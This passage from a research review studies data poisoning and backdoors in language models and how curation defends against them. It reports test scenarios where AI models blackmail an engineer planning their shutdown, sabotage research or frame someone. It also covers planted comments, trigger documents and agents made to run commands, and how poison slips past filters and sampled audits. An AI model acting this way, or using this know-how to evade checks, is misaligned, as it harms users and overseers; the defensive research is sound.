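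The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of distinctive state-media phrases, and the models supplied the rest 3% to 10% of the time. Messing, one of the researchers, later found higher rates in newer models. In a separate test, nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of cases.

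The pattern extends beyond China. Good Authority reported an audit of 38 countries, which found that GPT-5.5's answers in a country's own language favoured those in power more often if that country's media were less free. State media in the training data could cause this, but so could other differences between what people write in each language.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so ordinary Russian-language pages also tend to repeat the state's position.

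State media organisations write mostly for human readers, so their influence on models is not evidence of a deliberate attack on training data. Nobody has publicly documented a deployed model altered by deliberate poisoning of its pretraining data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of their expired-domain attack in two image datasets, and the only suspicious domain they found belonged to a reseller who used it to show adverts.

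The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded. Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it, and a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

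## What the findings mean for data curation

Data curation means choosing, cleaning and ordering the text a model trains on. If a few hundred poisoned documents can implant a behaviour however large the corpus, a filter has to remove nearly all of them. Removing most of them would usually be enough if the attack depended on the poisoning rate instead.

### How much a filter raises the attacker's costs

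Suppose that $T$ poisoned documents are enough to implant a behaviour, and that a filter catches a share $r$ of those it receives. For $T$ documents to get through, an attacker must on average submit

$$\frac{T}{1-r}.$$

The table applies this to three requirements from earlier experiments.

| Documents that must get through | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 99% | Filter catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
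| 250 (gibberish after a trigger) | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 2,500 (an agent runs a command on 1.4% of prompts) | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| 155,000 (0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus) | 1.5 million | 15 million | 155 million |

A given filter multiplies the number of documents an attacker must publish by the same factor in every row, but the number needed without a filter varies widely. One person with automated tools could publish 25,000 documents, while publishing 15 million would take an enormous campaign.

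If obstacles work independently, their effects multiply. Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 planted comments through an existing pipeline. An additional filter that caught 99% of the surviving comments would raise this to 19 million.

Filters also remove clean documents by mistake. A corpus of 260 billion tokens holds about 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of them discards 260,000. Losing that much ordinary text would hardly affect the model, but it makes the poison harder to find among the flagged documents. If an attacker submits 25,000 documents and the filter catches 24,750, fewer than one in ten of the flagged documents is poisoned, and a person spending a minute on each would need more than 4,000 hours to check them. At 15.2 trillion tokens, the same error rate flags about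 15 million clean documents, while the attacker still has to submit only 25,000 if the number needed to implant the behaviour stays constant.

The formula assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned document. Real classifiers make systematic errors, and might catch every poisoned document written in one style and none in another. Developers can measure $r$ only on kinds of poison they already know about, and Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can test their text on publicly released filters. A filter that catches 99% in testing may therefore catch much less of a real attack.

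### Deduplication, quality filters and provenance

Good evidence supports deduplication as a protection against memorization, because models reproduce repeated passages far more often than passages that occur once. It does little against poisoned documents that differ from each other. Hu and colleagues, whose documents covered 10,000 topics, point out that such free prose has no fixed template for a filter to detect. Their documents all contained the same command, so a search for unusual strings that recur across unrelated pages might have exposed them. But that search would not work for a planted opinion, which an attacker can word differently every time.

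Quality filters have a similar weakness, because they score pages on how well they are written, and poisoned pages can be fluent. A filter that looks for text labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a common format for poisoned documents, could also miss unlabelled poison that works almost as well. Graf and colleagues tested whether their planted company preferences needed that format. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the preference after pretraining rose by 19.0 percentage points with user and assistant labels, 19.3 with plain question and answer labels, and 18.2 with no labels. After clean fine-tuning, the unlabelled version had no remaining effect in that model, while the labelled ones kept just over 2 points, but differences this small could be noise.

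Provenance means where a text came from and who could have written it. An attacker cannot get round a provenance check by changing the wording. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive crawls of a page to find newly added comments. None of these methods has been tested yet. Removing comments would block most attacks of this kind if software could recognise every comment section, but it would also discard a lot of useful discussion.

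Website owners could help too. WordPress, a popular system for managing websites, ran 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found. Its default settings allow anonymous comments, so changing them could protect many sites at once.

These measures would not stop an attacker who publishes poisoned pages on their own website. Accepting only trusted sources would, but a developer who excluded Common Crawl from Dolma 3, for example, would lose 97% of its documents. Trusted sources can also carry planted text, as the research on Wikipedia snapshots showed.

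### Placing doubtful data early and enlarging the corpus

Wei and colleagues found that their models memorized less sensitive text when it appeared early in training, and also when it was diluted in a larger corpus. The evidence that early placement weakens backdoors is less direct. Training on clean data after the poisoned documents weakened backdoors, but no experiment has confined the poisoned documents to the start of a full pretraining run and then tested the finished model.

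Placing doubtful web text early is still a sensible precaution, since many developers already save their best data for the end. The data used last needs the strictest checks, because Tice and colleagues found that late documents can have an outsized effect. Late-stage datasets are also much smaller, so developers can examine each document more carefully.

Adding more clean text has made little difference to backdoors in experiments so far, so enlarging the corpus is hard to recommend as protection against them. It may even help an attacker if the developer enlarges the corpus by accepting pages that the filters used to reject, because more poisoned documents will also get through.

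### Why a dataset can pass an audit and still do harm

Developers often assemble training data from several sources and check each one separately. These checks can miss homeopathic learning, in which clean examples bring out a backdoor that the poisoned examples do not produce alone. In one set of fine-tuning runs, Clarke and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 number lists and varied the share of poisoned lists, which came from the German-speaking model. Models trained only on poisoned lists or only on clean lists never answered in German. When 30% of the lists were poisoned, the model answered in German 58.7% of the time if the prompt contained the trigger.

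An auditor who trained a test model on each part separately would have approved both parts, because the contrast that links the behaviour to the trigger exists only when the parts are combined. Reading the examples would not have helped either, because the lists contained no German.

A model could acquire a triggered behaviour without an attacker. Clarke and colleagues describe a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait. The subject that model specialises in could become the trigger for the trait in the new model, and tests on other subjects would miss it. They suggest that, before mixing the outputs, developers remove templates or tags that reveal which model produced an example, but they have not tested this.

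A safer audit would train a test model on the whole mix. This is practical for most fine-tuning datasets, but not for a pretraining corpus, where developers usually test a sample. If the behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents, a random sample can also mislead, because a 1% sample of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would contain two or three of them, far too few to produce the behaviour in the test model.

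### Filtering out harmful knowledge

Filtering has worked best when developers could specify in advance what to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, using less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A more selective version used a classifier to review the flagged documents from the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

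The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they had to judge each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better when the questions were multiple-choice, perhaps because they could sometimes guess the answer from the options. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 relevant documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted the fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards added after pretraining.

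The protection failed when researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models could use the passage, as an agent might use a search result. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

The 305 million tokens in the fine-tuning test were about 700 times as much text as the 250 gibberish documents. This suggests that a filter against a broad body of knowledge can miss a fair amount and still work, while missing 250 documents could be enough for a simple backdoor. The comparison does not measure leakage directly, because the fine-tuning text came all at once after pretraining. Biology documents are also easier to find, because they share a vocabulary that developers can list, whereas developers do not know an attacker's trigger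 in advance.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, and trained compute-optimal models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less computation than their largest token-filtered model to predict medical text equally well, but only about 30 times less than a model of the same size trained with whole documents removed. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject, and had no noticeable effect on more distant ones.

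Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging, because larger models might have been expected to learn more from whatever the filters missed. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear whether larger models that learn from fewer examples will need more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford's largest model was also far smaller than a frontier model.

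Mislabelled text made filtering much less effective. Rathi and Radford could still filter well with a poor classifier by setting it to remove more text, provided the model had enough pretraining compute. Removing individual tokens might also work against planted comments, since a developer could delete the comment and keep the rest of the page, but Rathi and Radford did not test this on poisoned data.

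Filtering is less reliable at preventing general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. In experiments discussed by O'Brien and colleagues, removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, while a model can pick up a general tendency from many kinds of text. They also suggest that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it. A backdoor is more like precise knowledge, so removing all the documents that teach it should prevent it.

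### How many documents it takes to implant a good behaviour

The evidence so far suggests that training a model to behave well in general takes far more text than implanting a simple backdoor. But if a few documents can implant a harmful behaviour, a few might also be enough to implant a useful one.

Tice and colleagues compared adding their 7.5 million documents about well-behaved AI systems with filtering out most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. Before post-training, filtering reduced harmful choices from 45% to 31%, while the added documents reduced them to 9%. In scenarios the added documents did not cover, the rate of harmful choices fell from 40% to 6%.

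The better-behaved models had slightly lower average scores on general benchmarks after post-training, by 2 to 4 points. They still became broadly misaligned after later fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only near the end, they used roughly 700,000 documents, an estimate based on average document length. They leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough as models and corpora grow.

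Training that starts from a finished model can use much less data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of harmful actions across three such tests, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

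| Additional training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first training set had about 10,000 conversations that all showed the right action, but it had only a modest effect. Explaining the reasons for the action helped much more. A set of advice conversations worked as well as the largest set with less than 4% of the text, even though the AI in them only advised a person facing the dilemma. The quality of the answers was crucial. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's written principles for its models, and without that step the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

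If each conversation is 1,000 to 3,000 tokens long, 3 million tokens would be 1,000 to 3,000 conversations. That is about seven times as much text as the 250 gibberish documents, and the model was trained on it after pretraining instead of having it scattered through a huge corpus.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on ordinary documents that described Anthropic's principles or told stories about AI systems that followed them, before teaching the models to hold conversations. A large mixture of both kinds reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. About 12,000 of the stories, totalling 30 million tokens, accounted for part of that improvement. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on documents about the principles lasted through reinforcement learning. The researchers expect more documents to help further, so the improvement had apparently not levelled off.

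A good general behaviour probably needs more text than a backdoor because it has to appear in every situation, without a trigger. It therefore competes with everything else the model has learned about how an AI might act, including many stories in which AI systems behave badly. A backdoor with an invented trigger avoids this competition because the trigger doesn't appear in clean text. If this explanation is right, a larger corpus would dilute a fixed number of good documents more than it would dilute a backdoor, but nobody has tested this directly.

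Adding documents can also fail to protect a model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their biology documents to contain false information, hoping that training on them would protect a model better than filtering alone. The rewritten documents gave no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on them often improved the filtered models' scores on the dangerous material. The researchers suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the subject without teaching them a consistent set of falsehoods.

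### What curation leaves to later checks

Some poisoned documents will probably get past any practical filter, so developers also need to check the trained model. Ordinary capability tests are not enough, because a backdoored model can score as well on them as a clean one.

Researchers are developing tests that look for hidden behaviour directly. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a benchmark of 56 models with implanted behaviours for comparing such tests, and a way of training a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning. It also describes simple classifiers that can detect from a backdoored model's internal activity when it is about to act dangerously. In these studies, researchers implanted the behaviours themselves, so it is less certain how well the methods would find a backdoor that nobody knew about.

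Developers can check an agent's actions without knowing the trigger. For example, if an agent needs a person's approval before it downloads and runs a program, the check applies whatever made the agent try. Such checks are much less useful against a slight preference for one company's products, because each biased answer may look reasonable on its own. Developers would have to compare many answers to find the bias.
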